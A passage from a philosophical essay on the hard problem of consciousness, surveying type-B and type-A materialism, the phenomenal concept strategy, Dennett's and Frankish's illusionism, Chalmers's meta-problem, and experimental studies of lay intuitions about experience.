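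His examples give the principle less support than they seem to, though. By his own account, someone who knew P could deduce that water is H₂O. So in each case where a conceivable claim matched a possible world, there was no lasting gap between the physical truths and the truth in question. He thinks only experience leaves such a gap, and it is hard to know how much the ordinary cases tell us about it. But physicalists who make an exception for experience should say why it is special. The usual attempts appeal to the way phenomenal concepts work. Ned Block instead treats identities such as "water is H₂O" as brute facts that need no explanation. Brown, in *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, sees this disagreement as an instance of an old dispute about whether every positive fact must have an explanation.

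David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Robert Stalnaker independently suggested another way to keep physicalism, on which "consciousness" means a certain non-physical property if the world contains one, and a certain physical property if it does not. We cannot rule out non-physical properties by reasoning alone, so we cannot rule out that zombies are possible. But if the world is wholly physical, zombies are impossible. Chalmers replies that this shows only how it might be conceivable that zombies are *possible*, whereas his premise is that we cannot rule out by reasoning that P holds in our own world without Q. If "consciousness" did have this conditional meaning, a reasoner who knew that the world contained only what P implies could deduce that people are conscious. The proposal is therefore closer to denying the modest conclusion than to accepting it.

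### Accepting only the modest step

Some readers may think that Mary learns a truth she could not have deduced, but not be persuaded that everything conceivable is possible. They should conclude that Q is not derivable from P and leave open whether experience is physical. The Mary and zombie thought experiments do not settle whether experience is a brain process that people can know about in two unconnected ways or something further.

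The modest conclusion still limits how a physicalist can explain experience. Chalmers points out that a physicalist who accepts it cannot explain experience as biologists explain genes, from the underlying chemistry alone. The physicalist has to add a bridging statement like the anaesthetist's and take it as basic, even if the statement is that a brain state and an experience are identical. Broad's archangel would have to smell the ammonia or ask someone who had, even if the smell were nothing but a process in the brain.

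## Accepting the gap while holding that experience is physical

Many physicalists accept that nobody could deduce Q from P but still hold that experience is physical. Chalmers calls this view type-B materialism, and it may be the most common kind of physicalism. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell cites a 2009 survey of philosophers. Of the 138 philosophers of mind who thought zombies either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible, 66 per cent chose the latter.

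The view requires a necessary connection between P and Q that no reasoning could reveal. Chalmers calls this a strong necessity and gives his reasons for rejecting it in *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*. He sees no plausible examples of strong necessities elsewhere and no good explanation of why there should be any. He also thinks that what is possible depends on what is conceivable in a way that rules them out. Physicalists have put the most effort into answering the first two objections.

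### Asking why a planet is itself

The simplest physicalist answer is that an identity needs no explanation. Greek astronomers called a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus and another in the evening sky Hesperus. Both are the planet Venus. One can ask how astronomers found this out, or why people used to believe in two objects. But nobody who accepts that there is only one would ask why Hesperus always has the same mass as Phosphorus.

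The philosopher David Papineau takes the same view of pain. He thinks scientists will have to discover which brain state pain is, because nobody can find out by reflecting on the concept. If pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, then asking why C-fibre firing comes with pain is confused, because it treats one thing as two. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, he argues that the impression of a gap comes only from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true, and that this conviction can persist even in people who have good evidence against dualism.

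Papineau also doubts that the missing deduction is what puzzles people about consciousness. He was struck that Chalmers left it off a list of possible causes of this puzzlement, though Chalmers had been calling it the source of the hard problem for more than twenty years.

The comparison with Venus is less helpful than it looks, though. Astronomers can explain why Venus appears sometimes before sunrise and sometimes after sunset, since it orbits closer to the Sun than we do. If pain is a brain state, it appears to a neurologist as a pattern of firing and to the patient as an ache, and the ache looks like a second property of the brain state. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, points out that in ordinary identities two concepts pick out one thing through two of its properties. If pain fits this pattern, physicalists avoid two kinds of thing but still have two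 kinds of property. So they need to show either that ordinary identities are less transparent than they seem, or that concepts of experience work in an unusual way.

### Can anyone deduce that water boils?

Block and Stalnaker (1999) argued in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that nobody can deduce even the truths about water from microphysics. Scientists have still explained water in physical terms, so being unable to deduce the truths about pain would not show that they cannot explain pain.

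Block and Stalnaker's example is boiling. Suppose the people of Twin Earth, whose lakes contain XYZ, have a complete physical theory and a full microphysical description of some H₂O boiling. What they call "boiling" looks like our boiling but is a different physical process. They would be right to say, in their language, that H₂O behaving that way would not be boiling, so they could hardly deduce that it would boil. Block and Stalnaker add that the point doesn't depend on Twin Earth. Someone on Earth who has never heard of molecules couldn't deduce from the same theory and description that the H₂O is boiling, because for all she knows the stuff in her own kettle is XYZ. She would have to learn from experience that the theory is about the stuff around her.

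Chalmers and Jackson replied that the people on Twin Earth are talking about what *would* be the case if there were some H₂O. To find out what follows from a physical description, one should instead suppose that it is true of one's own surroundings. If the people on Twin Earth discovered that their own lakes and kettles had contained H₂O all along, they would conclude that they had been boiling H₂O. The woman on Earth lacks only information about her location in the described world, which the definition of P's implications already includes.

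They also imagined a machine that would carry out the deduction. A supercomputer stores P and calculates how matter is arranged on the scale of kettles and lakes, and a virtual-reality device lets the user see and feel what people in any place would see and feel. Someone who knew nothing else about the world could use the machine to find out where the water is and at what temperature it boils.

The virtual-reality device matters because Chalmers and Jackson think we recognise water partly by how it looks and tastes. They therefore claim only that truths about water follow from physics together with the reader's location, the statement that there is nothing else, and all the truths about experience. If they are right, then apart from the location and that statement, experience is the only thing one has to add to physics to get everyday truths about nature.

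Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, sides with Block and Stalnaker. The disputed argument concludes that water is H₂O from two premises. The first is that H₂O is the stuff around here that behaves like water, and the second is that if this is so, then water is H₂O. Chalmers and Jackson hold that anyone who has the concept of water can know the second premise without further evidence. Polger answers that nobody has ever fully reduced water to H₂O, and that even if such a deduction were available, it might not be the only good way to explain something physically.

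Block and Stalnaker, by contrast, think that scientists usually identify things for reasons such as simplicity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this with Venus. Whoever first realised that Hesperus is Phosphorus probably did so because a theory with one planet is simpler than a theory with two.

They also discuss "ghost heat", an imaginary non-physical substance that accompanies molecular motion and does everything it does. P alone leaves open the possibility that ghost heat exists, and so that there are two sorts of heat. Chalmers and Jackson can exclude it with their clause that the world contains only what P implies. But people believe that clause largely because it makes for a simpler world. So even if we can use the clause to deduce that heat is molecular motion, we still rely on simplicity to justify the clause.

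Polger explains that if nobody can deduce the truths about water from physics, then a thing can be physical without being deducible from physics, since everyone agrees that water is physical. Chalmers would then lose the contrast between water and experience that one of his main arguments relies on.

Chalmers and Jackson seem to be right about boiling, since both versions of the example fail once the reasoner knows where she is. The larger question is harder to settle because nobody could carry out the deduction and check. But Chalmers notes that even if Block and Stalnaker are right, consciousness still differs from water, because we can form a clear idea of a zombie but not of something physically identical to water that isn't water. A physicalist who won the argument about water would still need to explain why pain is more puzzling.

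### Recognising, pointing and quoting

Many physicalists adopt what Stoljar named the phenomenal concept strategy. They propose that phenomenal concepts, such as the one Mary gains when she first sees red, have some special feature that prevents anyone from deducing truths about experience from physical truths, even though both are about the same brain states. If scientists could explain that feature physically, they would have a physical explanation of why we find a gap.

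On one version, phenomenal concepts are recognitional. Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that we think of our experiences in something like the way a hiker thinks of a kind of cactus that she can recognise but not name. A botanist who knows the species by its genes could talk to her for some time before either realised that they meant the same plant. But the hiker recognises the cactus by its look, so the botanist could help her by describing the look. Loar held that we recognise pain by nothing but the pain itself, so there is no intermediate property that a physical description could include to help us make the match.

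Others, including John Perry and Jenann Ismael, compare phenomenal concepts with words like "now". Suppose a passenger wakes up on a night train with a stopped watch and a timetable that gives the train's position for every minute of the night. She cannot work out where she is, because she doesn't know what time it is now. Perhaps Mary similarly knew all about a certain brain state, and on leaving the room she learned only that she was in *this* state.

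Chalmers objects that the passenger's ignorance of the train's position comes from her own point of view, so a controller who knew everything about the railway could not share it. But other scientists who knew all the physical truths could fail to know what red looks like to Mary, just as she once did. This seems a strong objection.

Papineau and Ned Block have defended a quotational account of how we think about experiences. Someone who has forgotten the title of a song can say "the one that goes like this" and hum it. The tune becomes part of what they say, much as quotation marks put a word into a sentence about that word. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau proposed that we think of an experience using terms of the form "the experience: —", and fill the blank with the experience itself or an imagined copy of it. Katalin Balog holds a similar view, on which a sample of the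 experience is part of the concept.

Papineau uses this account to explain why dualism is so compelling even to people who have never heard of Kripke or Jackson. Thinking about pain in this way feels a little like pain, while thinking about C-fibres does not. People can easily conclude that the C-fibre description leaves the pain out, but this is a mistake, because a thought can refer to pain without feeling like it.

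### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers has a general argument, which he calls his master argument, against every possible version of the strategy. Let C be the claim that people have whatever special feature a physicalist proposes. The strategy succeeds only if scientists can explain C physically and C explains why we have knowledge of our experiences that we cannot deduce from P. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of creatures that are physically just like us but lack the feature.

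If we can conceive of the physical facts (P) without the feature of our concepts of experience (C), then the physical facts don't explain why we have that feature. This leaves the physicalist with a new explanatory gap, between P and C, which is as hard to close as the original gap between the physical facts and experience.

Now suppose we cannot conceive of physical duplicates of us that lack the feature. Then the zombies we conceive of must have the feature too, but Chalmers thinks they lack some of our knowledge. When Zombie Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she learns to sort red things, and she can perhaps think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she learns nothing comparable to what Mary learns. If she has the feature but lacks Mary's knowledge, the feature can't explain that knowledge.

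He applies this to the quotational account by asking what an engineer would expect of a system built to form the thought "that state: N", with the physical state N inside the thought. The engineer would expect the system to know that it was in *this* state. If the engineer replaced N with a different state that did the same job, the system would know no more or less than before, so there is no reason to think it has any insight into what N is like. If we instead assume from the start that the embedded state is an experience, the account may explain what Mary learns, but only by taking experience for granted.

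The dilemma depends heavily on what zombies know. Balog argued in 1999 that when a zombie says "I am conscious", it says something true, because its word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet also think that zombies could have true and justified beliefs about their own inner states, though those states would differ from ours. Chalmers reads Papineau as holding much the same view, because Papineau thought that a silicon duplicate without experience would have concepts that worked just like ours.

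Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond the functional one. The zombie who says no seems to be right, whereas Chalmers and his physicalist opponents agree that if two humans had the same argument, the one who says yes would be right.

Balog also imagined people she called Yogis, who can directly recognise certain states of their own brains that do not feel like anything. She suggested that zombies might know their own states in this way. Chalmers answered that a Yogi who recognised a new state would learn only the trivial fact that this sort of state is this sort of state, whereas Mary learns something substantial.

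Chalmers's argument requires only that it is *conceivable* that zombies know less than we do. Physicalists who already accept that zombies are conceivable will find this hard to deny, because they would have to say that the zombies they imagined had some substitute for experience and knew it as well as we know our experience.

Balog gave a different reply in 2012, in a passage that Yetter-Chappell quotes. She agrees that no purely physical description of how our concepts are built will explain our substantial grasp of our experiences. An explanation has to mention that there is something it is like to have them. Physicalists can say this because they think that what it is like is itself physical.

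Chalmers regards accepting a gap between physics and phenomenal concepts as the most reasonable option for a physicalist. But he thinks the strategy then gives no support to physicalism, because it provides no reason to think such gaps are harmless, and a physicalist who already has an independent reason does not need the strategy. He seems right that it should not persuade someone who is undecided. But people who already have other reasons to be physicalists, such as the thought that pain must be physical if it can make someone move a foot, can use it to describe what thinking about experience would be like if they were right.

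Chalmers's critics also ask why anyone should believe in the gap. Foerster (2019), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Mind-Body Problem*, observes that some dualists rely on intuitions about Mary and zombies, but that the more satisfying arguments say that nobody can analyse the concept of experience in physical terms. He argues that if arguments for the gap succeed, they vindicate the phenomenal concept strategy. This is understandable, because physicalists who use that strategy predicted a gap that arises from a lack of connection between concepts. Dualists may reply that the concepts are unconnected because they are concepts of different things, which may be true but needs further argument.

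### A reasoner with different wiring

Yetter-Chappell also objects to the strategy, but she is not trying to refute physicalism. She argues that if physicalism is true, someone with a suitable brain could deduce Q from P, so physicalists should not say that a perfect reasoner would find a gap.

She begins with a computer that has two kinds of file. A descriptive file describes one of the computer's own possible states. A constituted file contains the state itself, as a quotational concept contains an experience. Suppose the active circuits form a triangle in one state, which she calls Δ. The computer also has a file describing a grid of 0s and 1s in which the 1s form a triangle. One could program the computer to compare this file with the constituted file containing Δ and find that they match.

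In Yetter-Chappell's computer, the comparison depends on the state itself. If the circuits formed a slightly different shape, the computer would match them only with a description that differed in the same way. The programmer could instead have given the computer a list of which file goes with which, but then the matches would be arbitrary, and a wrong list would have worked just as smoothly.

Suppose that a conscious being, Mary\*, has a brain that works like this, and that her Δ is the experience of red. The first time she sees a tomato, she immediately judges that *this* experience is the physical state she has read about. Yetter-Chappell argues that this judgement is knowledge. It is true if physicalism is true, and Mary\* makes it because it is true. She cannot observe the matching in her brain, but most people know that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true, without being able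 to say how they know it.

Yetter-Chappell also argues that Mary\* knows this *a priori*. She had to see red to get the concept, but seeing red is not her evidence that the experience and the brain state are the same. Similarly, a child has to learn what a triangle is before proving anything about triangles, but that lesson is not part of the proof.

Yetter-Chappell thinks the same argument works against recognitional and indexical accounts. On any account, the brain must store something that lets it pick out the experience, and a differently wired brain could match this with a physical description. She concludes that the gap is a quirk of human psychology, or perhaps a defect in human reason. Since our brains almost certainly lack the wiring to make this match, we would find zombies conceivable however much physics we learned, and a blue banana would fool a Mary with an ordinary human brain.

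This is a good argument against physicalists who think that even a perfect reasoner would find a gap, though some will deny that matching files counts as reasoning. It does not help anyone decide whether physicalism is true. If dualism is true, and the experience of red accompanies Δ without being identical to it, Mary\* would still have the same wiring, match the same files and be just as sure that the experience was Δ, but she would be wrong.

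Yetter-Chappell also points out that the matching depends on structure. It would work the same way if surgeons replaced the C-fibres with other fibres that functioned identically. So the example seems to assume that a brain state's structure is what matters to how it feels. Whether that is true is one of the things we would need to know to decide whether Levine's alien with the D-valves feels pain.

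### What happens to explanation

If no human can deduce Q from P, physicalists have to give up explaining experience the way biologists explain genes. They disagree about whether this is a loss. Papineau accepts that no one will ever explain why pain is a certain brain state, but he thinks there is nothing to explain. Yetter-Chappell agrees that if physicalism is true, such identities have no deeper explanation, just as the fact that *a* = *a* has none, and she thinks that Mary\* would no more ask for one than we would ask why a thing is itself. Block and Stalnaker think physicalists are giving up something no science has ever provided, since chemists never had a deduction for water either. Chalmers replies that their view misses what is satisfying about a good explanation of water, which lets us see why the molecules must behave as water does.

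Papineau is probably right that a true identity needs no explanation. But we also have to find out which identities are true, and this is much harder for pain and C-fibre firing than for the morning star and the evening star. A dualist who believes in laws linking brain states to feelings would expect the same experimental results as a physicalist. Physicalists choose the identity because it is simpler and because it lets pain have effects. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, scientists can explain why pain makes people limp by explaining how the firing does. Someone who had never been in pain could understand that whole explanation without learning that pain hurts.

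## Denying that there is a gap

Other physicalists say that someone who understood everything the brain does in pain would have nothing left to learn about pain. Chalmers calls their view type-A materialism. Some of them say people are conscious, but that "conscious" just means having certain abilities, such as using and reporting information. Others reserve the word for something beyond those abilities and say nobody has it. Chalmers treats this as a difference in wording, since both groups agree about what people have and lack.

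In an election, people vote, officials count the votes and someone takes office, and nobody thinks the election is a further event that this activity produces. Reducing Suffering, a website whose author defends type-A materialism, suggests that consciousness may likewise be a name for many processes in the brain. If so, a perfect reasoner who knew P could deduce that people are conscious just as they could deduce that people hold elections.

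### Subtracting the functions

Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, lists what impresses him about his own consciousness. He delights in some things and is dismayed by others, has sinking feelings he cannot name, can hold only a few items in mind at once, and weeps when he vividly remembers the death of someone he loved. He says that each of these is a function or a disposition to perform one. He thinks that if they were all subtracted, nothing would remain except a "weird conviction (in some people)" that there is a leftover quality with no power to move, delight or annoy anyone.

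If the coffee drinker could no longer recognise the smell, tell it from burnt rubber, want the coffee, remember a kitchen or say anything about any of this, it is hard to say what the smell would then be, or what it would mean for the smell to be there.

Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, also explains why people believe in the leftover quality. The nose turns molecules into nerve signals, and nothing in the brain turns those signals back into an aroma, the way a television turns a broadcast back into a picture. So he thinks that brain activity represents qualities such as aromas but doesn't have them. He borrows a comparison from a correspondent, Richard Power, who notes that in front of the *Mona Lisa* we can see both the oil paint and the woman it depicts. We are aware only of what our own perceptions depict, but we think of them as pictures and suppose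 that we can see the paint too. Since this paint doesn't look like brain tissue, we conclude that it is made of something ghostly. Dennett calls the result a "theorist's illusion", a product of bad theory.

He would replace the hard problem with what he calls the hard question, which is what happens after something enters consciousness. Answering it means finding out what each conscious state causes or makes possible. He expects the hard problem to disappear as scientists do this.

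Dennett is surely right that nothing in the brain recreates the aroma for an inner audience, but the hard problem doesn't assume that anything does. Someone can agree that there are only signals, and that no part of the brain smells of coffee, and still ask why it feels like anything to have those signals.

Chalmers replied that the 1996 list leaves out the most obvious items, such as the visual field itself and how emotions feel. He suspects that Dennett is describing himself as an outside observer would. He also reports Gregg Rosenberg's answer to the subtraction argument. Without hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour would be left, yet colours also have brightness and saturation. Similarly, even if no experience could survive the loss of every function, it would not follow that experience is nothing but functions. This defeats the argument as Dennett states it, but leaves open what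 the further thing is.

### Reports and seemings

Dennett's method uses people's reports of their experience as data. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, retells the story Dennett uses to explain it. A tribe believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Visiting anthropologists write down everything the believers say, treat the god as whatever these beliefs describe, and take no position on whether the beliefs are about anything real. Dennett wants scientists to treat reports of experience the same way.

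This method seems a sensible place to start, but it is unclear what it should do with someone who says, "It still seems to me that the coffee smells of something." They could mean that they are inclined to judge and say so, a disposition that a brain mechanism could explain. They could also mean that they are having an experience. Dennett thinks the first kind of seeming is the only kind. Chalmers objects that the method then assumes its own conclusion, because it counts only reactions and reports as needing explanation.

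Dennett also argues that the second kind of seeming makes little sense, as Frankish (2016) recounts in *Not Disillusioned*. When a picture is shown repeatedly with a brief blank between showings, people can fail to notice that part of it keeps changing colour. Did their experience of that part change before they noticed? If it did, people can be wrong about their own experience, perhaps all the time. If it didn't, their experience seems to depend on their judgements, as Dennett maintains. And if they don't know, it is unclear what could settle the matter.

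The first answer is less damaging than Dennett suggests. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, accepts that people have illusions about their experience. For example, he thinks vision seems fully detailed out to the edges but isn't. People can be wrong about how detailed an experience is and still have it. The puzzle is a strong objection to the view that people can never be mistaken about their own minds, but one can believe in experience without holding that view.

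### Vitalists and light

Dennett imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are only the easy problems of life. The hard problem, the vitalist says, is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett would reply that the vitalist claims to imagine this but cannot really do so. He thinks that people who claim to imagine zombies are in the same position. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland similarly counts arguments of the form "I cannot imagine how" among the flaws in the case for setting consciousness apart from other problems.

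Chalmers again answers that real vitalists doubted only that mechanisms could perform these functions. His test case is Broad, a vitalist who also wrote about consciousness. According to Chalmers, Broad thought that the functions of living things needed a non-mechanical explanation, but he also held that "being alive" simply means behaving in certain ways, and he did not think the same of the smell of ammonia.

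Hardly anyone seems to have made this mistake about life, so Dennett's analogy can't be used to show that scientists have already watched it being made and corrected. But his vitalist was imaginary from the start, and Dennett can still ask how Chalmers knows that the zombie isn't a mistake of the same kind.

The imaginary vitalist seems confused because, once we have seen a thing feed, grow, heal and breed, we have no reason to suspect that some further ingredient, life, might be missing. In the case of conscious experience, we do at least appear to have a reason, because each of us seems to find such an ingredient in our own case. The analogy therefore shows what the mistake would look like if people were making it, but Dennett needs a separate argument that they are.

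Paul Churchland's sceptic about light has more detailed arguments, each modelled on an argument about experience. The sceptic says that luminescence is available only from the "visual point of view", that a blind Mary could learn all about electromagnetic waves without knowing what luminescence is, and that we can conceive of a universe with all our waves in which everything is dark. Chalmers's general reply about luminescence works against each of these. In the dark universe, for example, the same waves would bounce off the same objects, and only the experience of seeing them would be missing. If Churchland means something else by "luminescence", there is no reason to believe in it.

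### Evidence for experience

Dennett also accuses Chalmers of arguing in a circle. Physicists added mass and charge to their list of basic properties because they had independent evidence for them. Chalmers wants to add experience, and his only evidence, Dennett says, is a belief in experience. He compares this with "cutism", the proposal that since some things are just plain cute, physicists should treat cuteness as a basic property too.

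Chalmers replies that experience is one of the things that need explaining, as he thinks anyone can tell from their own case, and not something he introduced to explain other things. He compares it with space and time, since all the evidence for them is about where and when things happen, and nobody calls that circular. Cuteness is different, because once we have explained how cute things look and behave, and why people respond to them as they do, only the experience of finding them cute is left to explain.

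He adds a general reason for treating experience as an exception. When we observe anything outside ourselves, we learn about its structure and what it does, so we have no reason to believe it has any further properties. We seem to have access to more than that only in our own case.

This answers the charge of circularity, provided people do observe their own experience. A type-A materialist will say that they don't, and that they have only a strong inclination to judge that they do. Chalmers thinks such a counterintuitive claim needs very strong arguments, and mentions informal surveys in which most people, even at Dennett's own university, said that something besides functions needs explaining. His demand for strong arguments is fair, but the surveys show only how many people have the inclination.

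### What illusionists deny

Frankish has done the most to develop the view that this inclination is mistaken. Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. We could revise physics to allow for it, look for a known force that explains it, or look for the trick. Frankish sees the same options for experience. Dualists choose the first, most physicalists the second, and illusionists the third.

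Illusionists deny that mental states have phenomenal properties, whether physical or non-physical. These properties are the qualitative feels that are supposed to make it like something to smell coffee or be in pain. Illusionists accept that people see, hear, taste and suffer, that these episodes affect people powerfully, and that it is natural to talk about how they feel. In a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real?*, a response to his work, Frankish says that illusionists reject only "a certain theory of what conscious experiences are".

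When the coffee drinker sniffs, the brain enters a complicated state that registers the chemicals, calls up memories and prompts a reach for the cup. The drinker's introspection, the means by which people know their own mental states, picks up this state without its details and represents it as one simple inner quality. Frankish calls the physical property that causes this misrepresentation quasi-phenomenal. The property has no felt quality, so it poses no special problem.

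Illusionism removes the gap between P and Q by holding that P implies every truth about experience. On this view, "someone is in pain" follows from P if it means that someone is in a state with the right causes and effects, and it is false if it means that someone has a phenomenal property.

Frankish distinguishes this strong illusionism from a weaker view, held by many physicalists, that feels exist but lack some of the features people ascribe to them, such as being private or impossible to describe. He doubts that the weaker view is stable, because it is hard to say what remains of a feel without those features. Chalmers agrees that only the strong version would remove the hard problem, which arises as long as there is something it is like to be us, whether or not this is private or indescribable. Micu (2022) reports in *The Derivability Gap* that Papineau objects to the label. Papineau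 thinks Chalmers puts ordinary materialists, who believe that consciousness is real and that dualist intuitions about it are false, in the same category as people who deny consciousness altogether.

Frankish accepts that we are all zombies in the technical sense, since zombies lack only phenomenal properties and he thinks we lack them too. But he rejects the usual description of zombies as dark inside. He thinks having an inner life means being aware of one's own states in a way that creates the illusion of phenomenal properties, and zombies would have that awareness too. In his view, people who picture zombies as different from us are wrongly picturing creatures with different powers of introspection.

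He has two main arguments for the view. One is that when a property resists physical explanation and shows up from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is usually that it isn't there. The other is that people can think and talk about their mental states only by representing them, and any representation may be inaccurate. Nobody can check introspection by looking from another angle or using an instrument.

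The first argument is weaker than it sounds. Physicists in the 1890s could not explain where the energy of uranium's rays came from, yet the rays were real. But they could detect the rays in several independent ways, and we can't do that with feels. Because feels are strange and we have only one source of evidence for them, there is some reason for suspicion, though how much depends on how reliable that source is.

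### Whether pain could merely seem to hurt

John Searle objected that with consciousness there is no difference between appearance and reality, so if it seems to me that I am having an experience, I am having one. Frankish replies that this depends on what "seems" means. Searle is right if it means having an experience of a certain kind, but illusionists use it to mean that introspection represents the person as having one. They compare this with a wooden object made by the psychologist Richard Gregory. From one angle it looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions, but from any other it is ungainly and has a visible gap.

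Chalmers agrees that strong illusionism is coherent, because an illusion can be a false judgement and need not be an experience. But he thinks it is false, because it implies that nobody ever feels pain, and people sometimes do.

An illusionist will say the theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers accepts this, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. He admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of this exchange and that his own can look like stamping one's foot.

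Frankish thinks that experience could count as a datum in this way only if people had access to it that ruled out error, and that no causal process could provide such access. Chalmers does hold that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, but Frankish argues that this acquaintance could never affect what anyone thinks or says, because thinking and speaking go through fallible representations.

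But data don't have to be beyond doubt. A chemist's thermometer reading is evidence even though it could be wrong. We can likewise treat the painfulness of pain as evidence, and give it up if a good enough theory shows that we are mistaken. No such theory exists yet, and Frankish acknowledges in *Not Disillusioned* that illusionists can at best offer vague sketches of how the illusion arises. For now, it seems reasonable to keep believing that pain hurts.

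Illusionists face a difficulty that does not arise with other illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Anyone can measure the lines and understand how they can be equal but look unequal. François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, points out that we find it hard even to make sense of the idea that experience seems to exist but doesn't. He wants illusionists to explain this too, and he traces it to an inborn theory we have about our own minds.

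### The meta-problem

Whether or not experience is an illusion, people say that they can't see how it could be physical, or that explaining behaviour doesn't explain experience. Chalmers calls these statements problem reports, and calls the task of explaining them the meta-problem of consciousness. Since making a report is behaviour, the meta-problem is, strictly speaking, one of the easy problems.

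Chalmers requires any explanation of why people find consciousness mysterious to use what he calls topic-neutral terms, which do not mention experience. Saying that consciousness is mysterious and people have noticed would bring back the hard problem. Even a dualist who thinks that experience moves the body may be able to accept this rule. If experience always affected the brain by carrying out a certain calculation, one could describe the calculation without saying what carried it out.

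The ability to keep track of one's own states doesn't fully explain why people find consciousness puzzling. Any intelligent system needs some record of its own states. For example, a robot that can tell that it sees a wall, and that it might be wrong, will do better than one that can't. But people also keep track of their beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and few of them wonder how a brain could have such a belief. Being able to recognise something without knowing its name doesn't explain the puzzlement either, since hikers who recognise a cactus in this way don't suspect that it is non-physical.

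Chalmers thinks a better answer will say that our models of ourselves are simplified in a particular way. A person looking at a ripe tomato has no use for keeping track of the millions of cells that respond to it, so it is much more convenient for the brain to represent the person as directly aware of a simple quality, red. Someone who relied on such a model would probably say that red is simple, that they know it directly and that no account of cells captures it. Jackson offers an explanation of this type when he says that Mary seems to learn something non-physical because the senses deliver complicated information at a glance.

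### Whether an answer would undermine the belief

If we could explain a community's belief in a god entirely by its history and fears, the belief would no longer be much evidence that the god exists. Similarly, if scientists one day fully explain our belief in experience without mentioning experience, we would seem to have no good reason for the belief. Chalmers calls this a debunking argument, and he regards arguments of this type as the best case for illusionism.

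He has several replies, and the most useful compares the belief in experience to a belief about a table. A neuroscientist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing signals in my brain, without mentioning a table. Someone could also produce those signals by stimulating my brain when no table was there. Yet nobody thinks this undermines my belief, because a table did in fact cause the signals. An explanation that doesn't mention something may still describe a process that the thing caused or constitutes. To debunk the belief in experience, we would have to show that experience played no part in producing it.

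Chalmers also argues that a belief about one's own experience partly consists of that experience, so a zombie would not have the belief, and that acquaintance with the experience justifies the belief whatever causes it. These replies will persuade few people who don't already share his view of experience, and he accepts that some discomfort remains. If the structure of the brain would make us say the same things with or without experience, it looks like luck that we are right. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point rudely, saying that on Chalmers's theory the physical Chalmers writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and they happen to be correct "by a separate and additional miracle".

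Chalmers prefers to avoid the miracle by saying that experience carries out the processes that produce the reports. The nerve cells that carry out the brain's computations clearly do something, even though a programmer could describe those computations without mentioning the cells. Similarly, experience might help produce the reports even if the processes can be described without mentioning it. He admits that it is not at all easy to see how this could work.

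A full answer to the meta-problem could therefore undermine the belief or leave it intact, depending on something the answer doesn't include. An illusionist and someone who thinks that experience carries out the relevant processes could accept the same explanation. The illusionist would add that the processes are all there is, and the other that experience carries them out. This supports the argument in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* (White, 2020) that work on the meta-problem will probably not make the hard problem easier. Such work may still narrow the options, because a good explanation of the reports would make it harder to believe in experience that has no effect on what people say.

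### What people outside philosophy think

Chalmers assumed that these intuitions are widespread, but he called this an empirical question and hoped that researchers would test it. The evidence so far is mixed, partly because researchers have asked people very different questions.

*Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, 2018) reports six studies in which people judged whether science could ever fully explain various psychological phenomena. Participants were more likely to doubt this for phenomena that people know about by looking inward, such as feeling empathy, than for others, such as reaching for an object. Chalmers cites this as support for the idea that people find experience hard to explain. But participants also doubted that science could explain things that make humans seem special, such as appreciating music, and things that involve the will. Judged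 by involvement of the will, acting immorally was a harder case than having a headache. Since a headache is a very clear example of experience, these judgements are not simply about the hard problem.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported in 2010 that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot can see red than that it can feel pain. They concluded that people outside philosophy have no single concept that covers both, and so lack the concept of experience that the hard problem depends on. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir, 2019) extended the work across cultures and challenged the assumption that people in general think there is a problem. Chalmers answers that "see" has a functional meaning as well as an experiential one, and a robot with a camera fits the functional meaning. People could also find it puzzling that pain hurts, or wonder whether other people's red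 looks like their own, without having a general word for experience. This is a reasonable reply to the robot study, but it also makes such studies poor evidence either that people have the concept of experience or that they lack it.

Rodrigo Díaz (2021) asked this question more directly in *Do People Think Consciousness Poses a Hard Problem?* and concluded that the intuition is not widespread. His conclusion is in tension with the survey in which most people thought Mary was missing something, though someone can think that and still expect scientists to explain colour vision completely. Chalmers had predicted that more people would have intuitions about what a person can know than about what is conceivable, and that more would think consciousness is hard to explain than would think it is non-physical.

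Iris Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, tried to find the source of the reaction to Mary. In five experiments, people without philosophical training judged how much an experience would change a person. They expected a change only if the experience seemed rooted in the body, and the more bodily it seemed, the greater the change they expected. People with stronger dualist leanings also expected a greater change. Berent suggests that seeing red seems momentous because people associate it with the eyes and the body, whereas knowing how colour vision works seems to belong to an immaterial mind. If she is right, Mary's discovery impresses people because seeing colour strikes them as physical, which is nearly the opposite of the knowledge argument's conclusion.

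Her results may explain why the story grips people, but they don't show whether Mary could have deduced what red looks like. Berent herself says that they cannot settle whether consciousness is distinct from the physical. Findings like Díaz's are relevant to where the intuition comes from. If few people have it until they study philosophy, it is less likely to be what Frankish suggests it may be, an illusion built into everyone's introspection. Training might have given people a mistaken intuition, or it might have helped them notice a real difficulty, as it does in mathematics. Most people who have never studied physics expect heavy things to fall faster, and physicists don't count this as evidence that they do.

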